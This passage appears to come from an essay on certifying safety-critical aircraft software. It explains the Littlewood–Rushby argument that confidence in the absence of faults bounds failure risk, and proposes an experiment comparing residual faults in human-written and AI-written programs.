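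Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby supplied a mathematical reason why such rules might work. Careful development may give a good chance that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, even though it can't establish a tiny failure rate. Let p be that chance, and F the hourly failure rate if a fault does exist. The probability of n hours without a dangerous failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − F)ⁿ

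which never falls below p, however long the program runs. Take 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. Software known to fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of at least one dangerous failure in that time. Software that is 95% likely to be free of dangerous faults would have at most a 5% chance. A confidence of 95% is far easier to believe than a rate of 10⁻⁹, though engineers still have to justify it, and no formula tells them how much confidence a completed objective should add.

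The reply is weaker for AI-written code because it relies on the record of programs that people wrote. If the reviews, tests and traced requirements made those programs safe, the same checks should work on a model's code. But part of the safety may have come from programmers who understood the aircraft and avoided mistakes that no check would have caught. Chambers takes this view, arguing that quality and safety are built into a product, not inspected into it.

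An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Several teams would write programs to the same requirements, some using human programmers and others using AI agents, and every program would go through the same independent verification. Researchers would then search the finished programs for remaining faults. If the AI-written programs had no more faults than the human-written ones, regulators would have good reason to apply the existing rules unchanged. If they had more, developers would need extra checks aimed at the mistakes that models make, even if the models' first drafts contained fewer errors than the programmers'.
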